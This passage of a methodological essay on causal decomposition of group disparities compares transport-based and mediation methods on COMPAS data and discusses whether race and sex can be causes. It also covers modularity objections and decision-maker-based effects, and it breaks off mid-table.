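*Compas*, the page of code and results that accompanies their article, covers 7,214 defendants, of whom 34% are White (group 1) and the rest non-white (group 0). About 48% of the non-white defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended, a raw gap of −0.086. The mediators are age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. In the graph, race has arrows to all three, and age has arrows to prior offences and charge. The two groups differ in age, but the arrow from race to age can hardly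 mean that race changes anyone's age.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues fitted one random forest to each group and compared sequential transport with five other methods:

- Linear mediation analysis fits straight-line regressions, here for one mediator at a time, and adds up the three indirect parts.
- Normalizing flows are neural networks that learn how to generate the data along the graph, so that researchers can simulate outcomes from them.
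- Optimal transport matches whole profiles without using the graph.
- Penalized optimal transport spreads each person's match over many members of the other group, and the analysis then gives the person the average of their profiles.
- The fifth is a software package that Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2024), in *fairadapt*, describe. It matches ranks along a graph, much like sequential transport.

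| Method | Indirect | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential transport | −0.057 | −0.023 | −0.080 |
| Optimal transport | −0.060 | −0.027 | −0.087 |
| Penalized optimal transport | 0.038 | −0.039 | −0.001 |
| Normalizing flows | −0.061 | 0.000 | −0.061 |
| Linear mediation analysis | −0.091 | 0.005 | −0.086 |
| fairadapt | 0.000 | −0.031 | −0.031 |

With sequential transport, giving non-White defendants the profiles of White defendants lowers their predicted rate of reoffending by about 6 percentage points, and switching to the White defendants' outcome model lowers it by another 2 points. About 70% of the total is indirect. Fernandes Machado and colleagues do not claim these numbers are effects of race.

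The indirect estimates range from −0.09 to +0.04, mostly because of errors in estimation and in how the methods were applied, rather than disagreement about the role of the mediators. All six methods, applied as intended, should estimate the same averages here, at least if straight lines are a good enough approximation for the linear one. The total should equal the raw gap of −0.086, because there are no covariates and race has no parents in the graph.

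Penalized optimal transport misses the gap almost completely, probably because it averages the matched profiles. Suppose a defendant is matched equally to two people, one with no prior offences and a 30% risk and one with six prior offences and a 60% risk. Their mean risk is 45%, but a defendant with their average of three prior offences might have a risk of 55% if risk rises steeply at first and then levels off. Averaged profiles also vary less than real ones, so the moved group no longer has group 1's distribution and the derivation above does not apply.

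The indirect part of zero for fairadapt probably comes from how race is coded. The package moves everyone to a baseline group, and members of that group keep their own values. *Compas* codes non-white as 0. If the software took 0 as the baseline, the non-white defendants kept their own profiles, and their indirect part would be zero whatever the data were. The −0.031 would then compare the two outcome models at those profiles, like swapping the pay levels first in the degree example, and would leave out the rest of the gap. The profiles do change in *Fair-twin inspection*, an example from the package's developers with White as the baseline, where one non-white defendant aged 30 goes from 17 prior offences to 11.

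Without these two cases, the indirect estimates range from −0.057 to −0.091, and three of the four are close to −0.06. The comparison has no confidence intervals, but with groups of this size the raw gap alone has a margin of error of about ±0.024. Optimal transport and sequential transport nearly agree, although only sequential transport uses the graph. The derivation predicts this near-agreement, and it is not evidence for the graph.

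Sequential transport misses the raw gap by slightly more than optimal transport does. One possible reason is a weighting error in the code on *Functions for Sequential Transport*. When ranking a defendant's prior offences within group 0, the code should give the most weight to defendants of similar age, but it uses the difference in age as the weight and so favours the least similar. The effect on the results is hard to judge without rerunning the analysis, but the individual profiles would be affected most.

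The division among the mediators is also uncertain. Fernandes Machado and colleagues write that prior offences and charge contribute the most and age only modestly. But in the results on *Compas*, age contributes the most, at −0.035, followed by prior offences at −0.018 and charge at −0.004. The calculation holds later mediators at their factual values, so a defendant who becomes older keeps the same number of prior offences. If older defendants tend to have more prior offences because they have had longer to accumulate them, letting prior offences change with age would make age's contribution smaller and that of prior offences larger.

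### When a matched profile is the structural one

In a structural causal model, an equation determines each variable from its parents and a noise term that stands for everything else about the person. To find someone's counterfactual mediator, we keep their noise, change A and solve the equation again. Fernandes Machado and colleagues show that their method reproduces this answer in a linear model with normal noise:

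M = αA + ε_M,  Y = βM + γA + ε_Y.

A person in group 0 with mediator value m has noise m, so their structural counterfactual is m + α. Rank matching gives the same value because the two groups' distributions differ only by a shift of α. The indirect part is αβ and the direct part is γ. The result extends to several mediators if their equations are linear and the noise is again the same in both groups. In that case optimal transport also moves everyone by the difference in means, so the example gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. The simulated people with such different results came from a model whose groups differed in their correlations as well as their means.

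De Lara and colleagues give more general conditions under which optimal transport and a structural model agree. The causal graph must have no loops, and each person's observed values must determine a single counterfactual. The distribution that group 0 would have had as members of group 1 must match the one observed in group 1, which fails if the attribute and the mediators share causes. The structural model's map from observed to counterfactual values must also be the gradient of a convex function. Such gradients are the equivalent, in several dimensions, of functions that never decrease. Adding a constant to everyone's values meets this condition. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) stresses that transport maps in general need not come from any structural model.

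We cannot learn from data on the two groups whether people would keep their ranks. Suppose two people in group 0 have 10 and 14 years of schooling, and two people in group 1 have 12 and 16. Rank matching moves 10 to 12 and 14 to 16. But the person with 10 years might instead have had 16, and the person with 14 might have had 12. Both possibilities fit the observed distributions and give an average gain of 2 years. Plečko and colleagues also note that nobody can test the assumption that people keep their ranks.

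The indirect and direct parts can also be wrong even if every counterfactual profile is correct. The linear result requires ε_M and ε_Y to be uncorrelated. Fernandes Machado and colleagues do not state this in the example, but they require it elsewhere by ruling out unmeasured common causes of mediator and outcome. Let α = 2, β = 3 and γ = 1, so that the true indirect part is 6 and the true direct part is 1. Suppose that something unmeasured, such as family wealth, raises both M and Y, so that each extra unit of ε_M comes with one extra unit of ε_Y on average. The slope of Y on M within each group is then 4 instead of 3. Rank matching still moves everyone by exactly 2, and the total is still 7, but the indirect part becomes 8 and the direct part becomes −1.

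## What would make the same numbers causal effects of the attribute

In the linear example with family wealth, rank matching gave everyone the correct counterfactual mediator, but the indirect part was still 8 instead of 6, so a causal reading requires more than good matching. To check whether the decomposition gives effects of the attribute, we need to define "the effect of A through M" without referring to the decomposition formula, then find the conditions under which the formula equals that effect.

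### Natural direct and indirect effects

Let M(1) be the mediator value a person would have in group 1, and M(0) the value they would have in group 0. Let Y(a, m) be their outcome if their group were a and their mediator were m. The average total effect of A is E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. We can divide it by stopping halfway, at Y(0, M(1)):

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

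Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(1))]

Many authors use Y(1, M(0)) as the intermediate term instead, which moves any interaction from the direct effect to the indirect one. This is the same choice as the one between 4.0 and 4.8 in the degree example.

If Y is pay and M is schooling, Y(0, M(1)) is what a woman in group 0 would earn with the schooling she would have got in group 1. Statisticians call this a cross-world outcome because it combines two hypothetical lives. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, point out that nobody can observe such outcomes, even in a randomized trial. In their example of a drug with toxic side effects, one cross-world outcome is a patient's health on the drug if toxicity were what it would have been under standard care. Even if doctors could control toxicity, they would not know which level to choose for a patient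 on the drug.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues present sequential transport as a way to avoid cross-world assumptions. But they acknowledge that a member of group 0 with a moved profile is "inherently cross-world", and their conditions for a causal reading include the usual ones for natural effects.

With several mediators, we can define path-specific effects by choosing a group for each arrow. In the two-mediator spending example, education (M₁) comes before insurance (M₂). Write M₂(a, m₁) for the insurance a person would have in group a with education m₁. The effect through education, including any part that then passes through insurance, compares Y(0, M₁(1), M₂(0, M₁(1))) with the baseline Y(0, M₁(0), M₂(0, M₁(0))). The effect through insurance alone compares Y(0, M₁(0), M₂(1, M₁(0))) with the same baseline. If that example were causal, these effects would be the $320 and the $480, respectively.

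The path from education to spending that bypasses insurance is harder to identify. It involves Y(0, M₁(1), M₂(0, M₁(0))), which sets the same person's education to M₁(1) for spending and M₁(0) for insurance. The average generally depends on how M₁(0) and M₁(1) are paired within people, which none of the assumptions below determines. Sequential transport gives a number when it holds later mediators at their factual values, but only by assuming that people keep their ranks.

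### From the formula to the effect

By definition, the average cross-world outcome among people with covariates x is

E[Y(0, M(1)) | x] = Σₘ E[Y(0, m) | M(1) = m, x] · P(M(1) = m | x).

The distributional formula has Σₘ E[Y | A = 0, m, x] · P(m | A = 1, x) instead. The two agree if the mediators we see in group 1 can stand in for M(1) and the outcomes we see in group 0 can stand in for Y(0, m). *BayesGmed*, an article on software for mediation analysis, lists four conditions about confounding that permit these substitutions. We can combine the two that concern A, but we must also require a defined contrast and overlap.

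**The contrast in A must be well defined**, so that M(1) and Y(1, m) each have a single meaning. In *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021) describe this as a requirement that everyone exposed receive the same version of the exposure, which they think race typically fails to meet.

**Ignorability of A** requires that, given the covariates, nothing unmeasured influences both a person's group and their mediator or outcome. Benmarhnia and colleagues note that the common causes of race are mostly "diffuse historical and political processes" that no dataset contains. A proxy may help, depending on when in life it is measured. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, whereas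 socioeconomic position in adulthood is usually a mediator. Adjusting for the adult measure would remove part of the effect.

**Ignorability of M** requires that, among people in the same group with the same covariates, nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome. For example, two Black adults of the same age and region who differ in schooling must not also differ in parental wealth. Randomizing A would not ensure this. Fernandes Machado and colleagues include the condition on M in the body of the sequential transport article, but the abstract mentions only the randomization or ignorability of A, which gives the impression that randomizing A is enough.

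**A must not affect any confounder of the mediator and the outcome.** Suppose race affects the neighbourhood a child grows up in, and the neighbourhood affects both schooling and adult health. Neighbourhood confounds schooling and health if we leave it out, but treating it as a covariate holds fixed something that race changes. The condition lets us drop "M(1) = m" from the cross-world average, and a randomized trial of A cannot guarantee it.

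Two health studies show how difficult this is in practice. *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a study of Black and White residents of Louisiana, acknowledges that long-standing racialization makes the condition hard to enforce. It treats the other conditions on confounding as met after checking for significant associations among race, mediators and outcome. That confidence is misplaced, because such checks can't rule out an unmeasured common cause. *The mediating role of systemic inflammation and moderating role of racialization* examines dementia and counts a gene variant, APOE-ε4, as a confounder affected by race. The variant is more common among the study's Black participants and is associated with both inflammation and dementia. But being classified as Black doesn't change anyone's genes, so race affects the variant only if race includes ancestry.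 Whether the graph should have an arrow from race (A) to the variant therefore depends on how A is defined.

**Overlap** requires that both groups occur at every combination of covariates, and that group 0 contain people with the mediator values it receives from group 1. Unlike the other assumptions here, we can largely check this one in the data. Benmarhnia and colleagues cite research on segregation and premature birth in which some combinations of race and social position were so rare that the regression estimates were based on little or no data.

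### Three worlds with the same data

Suppose 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have a degree (M = 1), and that savings, in thousands, are 10 for everyone with a degree and 0 for everyone else. The group means are 8 and 2, so the gap is 6. Giving group 0 group 1's share of degrees raises its mean from 2 to 8. The pathway through M therefore accounts for 6 and the direct pathway for 0.

In the *inheritance world*, everything depends on whether a person's ancestors were allowed to own land (H), which is true of 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Landowning families leave their children 10 and also send them to college, but the degree itself earns nothing.

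In the *tuition world*, H has the same distribution and landowning families still pay for college, but they leave no money, and the 10 comes from the degree.

In the *admissions world*, ancestry plays no role. Colleges admit 80% of applicants who write "group 1" on the form and 20% of those who write "group 0", and pick at random within each group. The degree itself adds the 10 to earnings.

| World | Effect of A on mean savings | Gap closed by giving group 0 group 1's share of degrees |
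|---|---|---|
| Inheritance: H fixes M and Y | 0 | 0 |
| Tuition: H fixes M, and M fixes Y | 0 | 6 |
| Admissions: A affects M, and M fixes Y | 6 | 6 |

The descriptive reading is true in all three worlds, and the mediator reading is true in the tuition and admissions worlds. The attribute reading is true only in the admissions world, where changing what an applicant writes would change their chance of a degree. A larger sample, a better regression or a transport map would still give 6 and 0 in all three worlds.

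Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, make a similar point with two models of university admissions. In the first, men apply more often to departments with high admission rates, and in the second, the university favours men. Both produce a gap of 14 percentage points. A decomposition by department would distinguish the two models, since it would put the 14 points in the indirect part for the first and in the direct part for the second, but no decomposition by degree can distinguish the three worlds.

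Recording H would help, but only if we also know whether A causes it. In the inheritance and tuition worlds, people with the same H have the same savings in both groups, so the gap standardized by H is 0, which is the effect of A. Suppose instead that H is whether the authorities allowed the person to own land, and that they decided this by group. H is then a consequence of A. The records could be identical and the standardized gap would still be 0, but the effect of A would be 6.

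The decomposition can also get the total effect right but divide it wrongly between pathways. Suppose a club admits 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 because of their group, and gives each member a degree and 10 in savings. The degree itself has no effect on savings. The total effect of A is then 6, none of it through the degree. The decomposition still attributes 6 to the degree and 0 to everything else, because club membership is a mediator–outcome confounder that A affects.

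### Confounded or undefined

"Race can't be randomized" covers two separate problems, though people often give it as a single reason for caution. The effect may not be identified, meaning that it is well defined but can't be computed from the data. It may also be undefined, because nobody has said which effect they mean.

In the tuition world, the effect of A is well defined but not identified. Let A be what an applicant writes on the form. We know exactly what it would mean to change that, and the effect of changing it is 0. The effect estimated from the data is 6 because ancestry is related to both A and M.

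Conversely, suppose a lottery at birth assigns each child to group 0 or group 1, so that nothing confounds A. Half of the children assigned to group 1 grow up in group 1 families and later have savings of 10. The other half stay with their own families, are labelled "group 1" in public records and later have savings of 2. Children assigned to group 0 have savings of 0. The average gap between the groups is 6 and is entirely causal, but moving a child would add 10 and relabelling one would add 2. "The effect of being in group 1" could mean either of these effects or their average under this particular lottery, and a larger sample would not settle which.

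We can't say whether sex is ignorable until we define the change we mean, because that definition determines what counts as a confounder. If the change is to a person's sex at conception, schooling comes afterwards and is a mediator. If the change is to the first name on a job application, the applicant's schooling is already settled, and it is a confounder if male and female applicants differ in it. Whether a cause must be something we could change at all is a further dispute.

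A claim about changing only the mediator avoids both problems with A. For example, *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (Shen, Visoki and colleagues, 2024) treats the group gap as non-causal and makes assumptions only about the mediator.

### Why race has no parents in the graph

If a graph has no arrow into A and no hidden common cause of A and another variable, A is exogenous in that graph, so E[Y | A = 1] equals E[Y | do(A = 1)] and the gap is a total effect. Researchers who draw race this way because they have no data on its causes can get this result without arguing for it.

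Fernandes Machado and colleagues call this placement of race a notational convention. They later write, however, that the attribute A "is assumed exogenous (a root node)" in the setting they consider, and that conditioning on it therefore gives the same result as intervening on it. The first statement is the better basis for interpreting their COMPAS results, because nothing in that application supports the assumption that race is exogenous.

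White and non-white defendants in the COMPAS data differ in age. Under the convention that race has no parents and shares no hidden causes with age, their graph can represent this difference only with a path of arrows from race to age. But the difference could come from birth rates or migration. It could also come from arrests, because if both race and age affect who gets arrested, the two can be related among defendants even when they are unrelated in the population.

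The arrow also makes age a mediator in the decomposition. If the numbers were read as effects of race itself, age's share of the indirect part would be an effect race has by changing defendants' ages.

Other researchers draw a different causal graph for the same data. Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and gender as confounders and join each to race with a two-headed arrow, which stands for shared causes outside the graph. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, an analysis of peer review at the US National Institutes of Health, uses the same kind of arrow for an applicant's race, gender and ethnicity. A two-headed arrow is more believable than an arrow from race to age, but it means that part of the gap is no longer an effect of race.

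### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

In 2018 Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim proposed a way to split a gap that allows for this. They accept do(A) for attributes such as race and give the confounded part a place of its own. With group 0 as the baseline, one version of their formula, as Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, restate it, has these parts:

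- Spurious: E[Y(0, M(0)) | A = 1] − E[Y(0, M(0)) | A = 0]
- Indirect: E[Y(0, M(1)) | A = 1] − E[Y(0, M(0)) | A = 1]
- Direct: E[Y(1, M(1)) | A = 1] − E[Y(0, M(1)) | A = 1]

The middle terms cancel, so the parts add up to the raw gap. The spurious part compares the people actually in the two groups in a world where everyone has A = 0, so A can't produce that difference. The indirect and direct parts then change A only for members of group 1.

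In the admissions world the whole gap of 6 is indirect, and in the inheritance and tuition worlds it is all spurious. These splits are correct, but the split is the same in the inheritance and tuition worlds, so a large spurious part doesn't mean that changing the mediator would be useless.

Plečko and Bareinboim build on this with a template called the standard fairness model. Researchers sort the variables into an attribute, confounders that the attribute doesn't influence, mediators that it may influence, and an outcome. They don't have to specify how the confounders affect one another or how the mediators affect one another. In its basic form, the model also assumes there are no hidden common causes between these groups of variables, except those linking the attribute to the measured confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, since an arrow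 only means that an influence is possible.

In such a model, do(A = 1) means replacing the equation for A with A = 1 and keeping all other equations the same. This is always possible on paper, but it specifies only what to compute, not which change to a real person the computation describes, so the effect of A is still not well defined.

The graph can also determine, before anything is estimated, that some parts of the disparity are zero. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes, the spurious part is zero whenever the graph has no back-door path, which is a path from A to Y that begins with an arrow into A. In the graph of Fernandes Machado and colleagues, race has no arrows into it, so the spurious part must be zero. Rho and colleagues get the opposite result for COMPAS risk scores, where African-American defendants are 25 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5. Their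 graph, built with a search algorithm and some background assumptions, has no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect parts are exactly zero and the entire gap is spurious.

They then say that if a defendant who is not African-American had been African-American, the chance of a high score would have been 23 to 27 points higher through spurious paths. This contradicts their own graph, because without a directed path, changing a defendant's race leaves the score as it was. The spurious part compares different people under the same A.

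A spurious difference can still be harmful. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) observes that causal definitions of fairness permit differences along back-door paths, while definitions of health disparities include those differences. Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious gap in an algorithm's scores can be unfair.

### The same gender gap, direct and then spurious

Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, apply the standard fairness model to the Adult dataset, a widely used extract of American census data. The outcome is whether a person earns $50,000 or less. Their software splits the gap between women and men into parts, and a language model writes up the results. They analyse this gap twice.

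In the simpler analysis, education is the confounder and weekly working hours are the mediator. Women are about 19 percentage points more likely to have a low income, and about 16 of those points are direct. Berarducci and colleagues conclude that gender has a causal effect that partly explains the gap.

The larger graph has two confounders, family relationship and native country, and two mediators, working hours and occupation. Education no longer appears. The results, in percentage points, are:

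| Part | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.5 |
| Indirect, through working hours | 0.3 |
| Indirect, through occupation | 0.8 |
| Spurious, from relationship | 16.9 |
| Spurious, from native country | 0.0 |
| Total | 17.4 |

Now 97% of the gap is spurious, and Berarducci and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial discrimination. The raw gap also fell, from about 19 to 17.4 points. The choice of graph can't explain this change, because the raw gap depends only on gender and income. The researchers may have excluded people with missing answers on the new variables.

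Both graphs break the rule that the attribute must not influence a confounder, so the change from 16 direct points to −0.5 is not an improvement due to better adjustment. A person's sex can affect their education and their place in a family. For some family categories it does so by definition, since the relationship variable has separate values for husbands and wives.

Those categories also break overlap. To compute the total effect, the software compares women and men with the same relationship and country:

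Σ_z (P(low income | woman, z) − P(low income | man, z)) · P(z).

This requires the chance of a low income among women who are husbands and among men who are wives. The data contain almost no one in either group, so the numbers the software uses for them depend on how it handles nearly empty cells. Because so many people in the data are husbands, those numbers strongly affect the 97%.

A more defensible graph for sex at conception would have no confounders, which is how Plečko and Bareinboim draw gender in their admissions example. Relationship and native country would then become mediators or drop out, the spurious part would be zero, and all 17.4 points would count as an effect of gender. That version has problems too, because the survey data don't define which change to a person's sex is meant, and the mediators may still share unmeasured causes with income.

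## Whether a cause must be something that could be changed

The gender gap in the Adult data has no definite causal reading until somebody says which change to a person's sex it refers to. The statistician Paul Holland thought that no change would do, so race and sex have no effects at all. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this view a motto that he and Donald Rubin had made up, "no causation without manipulation". The argument runs as follows:

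1. A causal claim compares what happened to someone with what would have happened to them under some alternative.
2. That alternative must be something to which an experimenter could, in principle, have exposed the same person.
3. No experimenter could expose the same person to a different race or sex.
4. Race and sex therefore have no effects.

Holland accepts the claim that a student did well on an exam because her teacher coached her as causal, since the same student could have gone without coaching. He thinks the claim that she did well because she is a woman can only mean that women did better than men. He calls an arrow from an attribute to an outcome "meaningless", which rules out the usual mediation graph before any effects are estimated.

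In *Causation and Race*, Holland (2003) still gave race a role in causal studies, proposing to study how the effects of genuine causes differ between racial groups. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) reports this proposal alongside the motto. In the degree example, people with a degree earn 10 more than people without one in group 0, and 12 more in group 1. If degrees really raise pay by these amounts, the difference of 2 is the kind of effect Holland proposed to study.

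### Does a causal claim need a contrast?

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that an effect is relative to an alternative. This matters in practice when there are more than two groups, because "the effect of being Hispanic" could mean the effect of being Hispanic rather than White or of being Hispanic rather than Black.

Some explanations seem not to need a contrast. Robin Dembroff, Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Elise Sugarman give the example of Oona, who may not watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". They say the explanation works through the norms attached to childhood, not through Oona's age as such. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reply that the sentence fits two contrasts. We can ask what would happen if Oona were an adult and her parents treated her as one, or what would happen if she were still a child but people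 had different norms about children.

The same applies to race. We can ask how a gap would differ if a society attached different norms to race, without supposing that anyone's race changes. The contrast premise therefore still holds, but the contrast need not be between two versions of one person.

### Does the alternative need a manipulation?

"Nobody can manipulate race" could mean that doing so is merely impractical or unethical, like making people smoke for thirty years. It could also mean that doing so is physically impossible, like halving the Moon's mass to see what happens to the tides. Or it could mean that the idea is incoherent, like turning an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson, which is a shade of red.

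Holland requires only that an experiment be possible "in principle", so it need not be practical. Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, takes him to accept even manipulations that nobody can physically carry out. If so, Holland's objection to treating race and sex as causes must be that changing them is incoherent, and he does say that a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit.

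Holland also argues formally that because each person has only one value of an attribute, the difference between their outcomes under two values is undefined. But each student also has only one value for coaching, since she either had it or did not. Holland treats the cases differently because he assumes from the start that a student's coaching could have been different and that her sex could not, an assumption his notation records but does not justify.

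Whether race or sex can be intervened on depends on what race and sex are. If race is ancestry, someone with different ancestors would arguably be a different person. But if race is a social classification, a person can change race by moving to a country that classifies people differently. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* argues that on many constructionist views we can coherently ask what would have happened if a person's race had been different. In the case of sex, a different sperm would arguably have produced a different person, but changing one gene in the same embryo can switch its development from male to female.

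Holland's distinction between attributes and causes is also hard to apply to mediators. He counts a pupil's scholastic achievement as an attribute, and he is unsure about studying for an exam, because nobody can make a person study voluntarily. Applied strictly, his distinction would cast doubt on health status as a cause of medical spending. In *Causation and Manipulation III*, Elwert complains that some population scientists have even ruled out marriage and divorce as causes because experimenters do not control them.

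Judea Pearl, who introduced the do notation, holds that causality does not require manipulability as long as the structural dependencies are clear (summarised in Xu, Zhu and Coffman, 2025, *Gender Disparities in Rehospitalisations After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*). The operation do(x) only replaces one equation in a model, so we can compute its result even for a variable that nobody can change.

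Pearl is right that, in general, a cause need not be something we could change. If the Moon had half its mass at the same distance, its tide-raising force would be half as strong, however it had lost the mass. But we can say this only because we know from the law of gravitation what would stay the same, and we have no such law for race. In the earlier lottery example, moving a child to a group 1 family added 10 and relabelling the child added 2, and do(A = 1) could describe either change. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) lists "the physical validity of what an intervention means" among the assumptions behind such models.

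Clark and Maria Glymour replied to Holland's side in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Xu and colleagues group it with work that treats the effects of race and sex as comparisons between hypothetical populations with different social or biological assignments. This approach weakens the demand that the same people appear in both populations. For example, a new housing policy changes who meets whom, and so which children are born, but we can still ask how it affects average birth weight.

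The reply works better for a total effect than for a pathway effect. The natural indirect effect gives a person in group 0 the mediator value that the *same* person would have had in group 1. If the two hypothetical populations contain different people, that value does not exist, and we would have to draw a mediator value at random from the other population instead. We also still have to describe the assignments.

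In *Race as a Cause*, Woodward (2026) suggests that when nobody can manipulate a property, claims about its effects are often unclear and need disambiguating. This seems a better use of Holland's motto than his own. It also fits with Imbens (2019), who says in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* that the motto appeals to economists because they want results that bear on policy.

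The study by Xu and colleagues shows why it matters to specify what changing a person's sex would mean. They find that after coronary bypass surgery, women return to hospital more often than men in the 60 days after discharge, and that pressure in the large veins near the heart on the first day after surgery mediates part of this effect. Their formal setup treats gender as assigned at the start of the study, and their data include only people who had the operation. Changing someone's sex at conception would happen decades before the study starts and could change whether and when they needed surgery. Changing the sex on the hospital record would leave the patient's body as it was. Neither change obviously matches the pathway through venous pressure, which seems to require the same patient to have a different body on the day of the operation.

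### When the mediator is part of the attribute

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to causal models of discrimination, which compare people who are identical except for race. On a constructivist view, race consists partly of social facts, such as where people live and how institutions treat them. If we make two people alike in all of these, we remove much of the difference in race that we meant to study.

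In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann developed this into a problem about modularity. A causal model is modular if we can intervene on each variable without the intervention itself being a change to another, though the other may still change as an effect. Mossé and colleagues explain the problem with a bird that pecks at red objects. We can repaint an object without touching the bird, so colour and pecking are modular. But changing the object from red to blue is itself a change of shade, so "red" and "crimson" don't belong in one model as separate causes. If race is related to names, schools and neighbourhoods as red is to crimson, a model with arrows from race to them is not modular.

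To see how this affects a pathway split, suppose employers call back the following percentages of applicants. Howard is a historically Black university.

| | Howard graduates | Harvard graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 8 | 11 |
| White applicants | 9 | 14 |

The gap between a Black Howard graduate and a White Harvard graduate is 6 points. With the university as mediator, changing Howard to Harvard adds 3 points, and then changing race adds the other 3. We would call the first half of the gap indirect and the second half direct.

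Suppose that having gone to Howard is part of what it is to be Black in this society. Then the step from Howard to Harvard, which was meant to hold race fixed, changes part of it, so the indirect component of 3 includes some of the effect of race itself. The direct component of 3 compares Black and White applicants after removing that part. If we change race first instead, the direct component is 1 and the indirect component is 5. But changing race first requires a White Howard graduate, and an employer would infer something different from that graduate's degree than from a Black graduate's, so we haven't really held the university fixed.

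A statistician might call this an interaction and report the disputed 2 points separately, as in the degree example. That solves the arithmetic but doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the parts mean. When two causes interact, we can still change either one alone, whereas the natural effects for colour and shade would require an object that is both blue and crimson.

The objection depends on the mediator and on the theory of race. Mossé and colleagues distinguish "thin" constructivists, who base race on appearance and ancestry, from "thick" ones, who also include social facts. On a thin view, going to Howard can be a consequence of race and so a mediator. Even on a thick view, it would be odd to count venous pressure after an operation as part of someone's gender. Mossé and colleagues also note that an employer's decision cannot be part of what an applicant's race already was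 at the time of the decision. The same seems true of any mediator that comes after the change in question, although repeated treatment of this kind can help maintain the category.

### Race and its parts in separate models

Mossé and colleagues accept thick constructivism for the sake of argument but deny that it rules out causal models. They put features such as ancestry, name and education in a low-level model and race in a separate high-level model. A rule called an alignment assigns a race to each combination of low-level features. Different combinations can be assigned the same race, just as crimson and scarlet both count as red. Each model only has to be modular on its own, so it doesn't matter that we can't change race without changing some of its parts.

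For this to work, the alignment must be causally consistent, meaning that we should get the same result whether we change the low-level features and then translate, or translate first and then make the change at the high level. The bird passes this test if changing crimson to cyan affects its pecking as much as changing scarlet to turquoise does.

The callback table fails it badly. If ancestry determines race here, we could turn a Black applicant into a White one in four ways:

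| Change | Effect on callbacks, in points |
|---|---|
| Black Howard graduate to White Howard graduate | +1 |
| Black Harvard graduate to White Harvard graduate | +3 |
| Black Howard graduate to White Harvard graduate | +6 |
| Black Harvard graduate to White Howard graduate | −2 |

Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, where almost all the individual effects are close to their average. In their view, whether race groups people well enough for this is largely an empirical question. When the effects differ as much as they do here, someone has to decide which changes count and how to weight them, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this decision is partly normative.

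In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, an employer had fired a gay man. The majority of the US Supreme Court compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. In a pathway decomposition, the mediator could be "attracted to men" or "attracted to the same sex". Sex has a direct effect if the first is held fixed, but not if the second is.

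The two-model solution creates a problem for pathway analysis. If education is part of race, education is in the low-level model and race is in the high-level one, so neither model has a path from race through education to the outcome. We may still get a total effect of race, and we can study the effect of education in the low-level model. But there is an indirect effect of race through education only if education is not part of race.

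### Letting other features vary with race

*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) challenges the assumption, shared by both sides of the dispute, that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Leavitt defines effects on the decision-maker, so nobody's race has to change. For example, the same prosecutor could read the file of a Black or a White arrestee, and those files could also differ in other ways.

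In one example, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare arrests in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, with arrests on the wealthy Upper East Side. They object that when a Black person and a White person are both arrested in Brownsville, the White arrestee is "unexpected". Leavitt replies that this arrestee is still White, because membership in a race depends on actual or presumed descent, and so we can pair either race with any neighbourhood or criminal record. This avoids the modularity problem, but only for those who accept that descent determines a person's race. Mossé and colleagues think that theories restricted to ancestry and appearance have trouble with people who pass as another race.

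Let ȳ(z, v) be the average response if every decision-maker met someone of race z with other features v. Leavitt's two extreme cases are:

All-else-equal effect = Σᵥ ρ(v) · (ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v))

Within-race effect = Σᵥ q₁(v) · ȳ(1, v) − Σᵥ q₀(v) · ȳ(0, v)

The all-else-equal effect uses the same weights ρ for both races, while the within-race effect uses each race's own distribution of features, q₁ and q₀. A researcher can also hold some features equal and let others differ between the races. In health care, for example, McGuire and colleagues held health status equal between racial groups but left socioeconomic differences in place.

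Leavitt shows that a single randomized experiment can estimate all of these effects. Any given combination of race and other features must be equally likely to reach each decision-maker, and every combination the researcher gives weight to must occur. Race can be related to the other features in the files, but the estimate goes wrong if, for example, prosecutors who charge more readily also receive more files on Black arrestees.

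Leavitt applies this to an experiment by Zárate and colleagues, in which Hispanic adults in the United States rated a candidate from 0 to 1 after hearing a recorded speech. The experimenters randomized the candidate's stated ethnicity and the language of the speech. Leavitt takes his weights from real candidates for the House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| | Non-native accent | Native accent |
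|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
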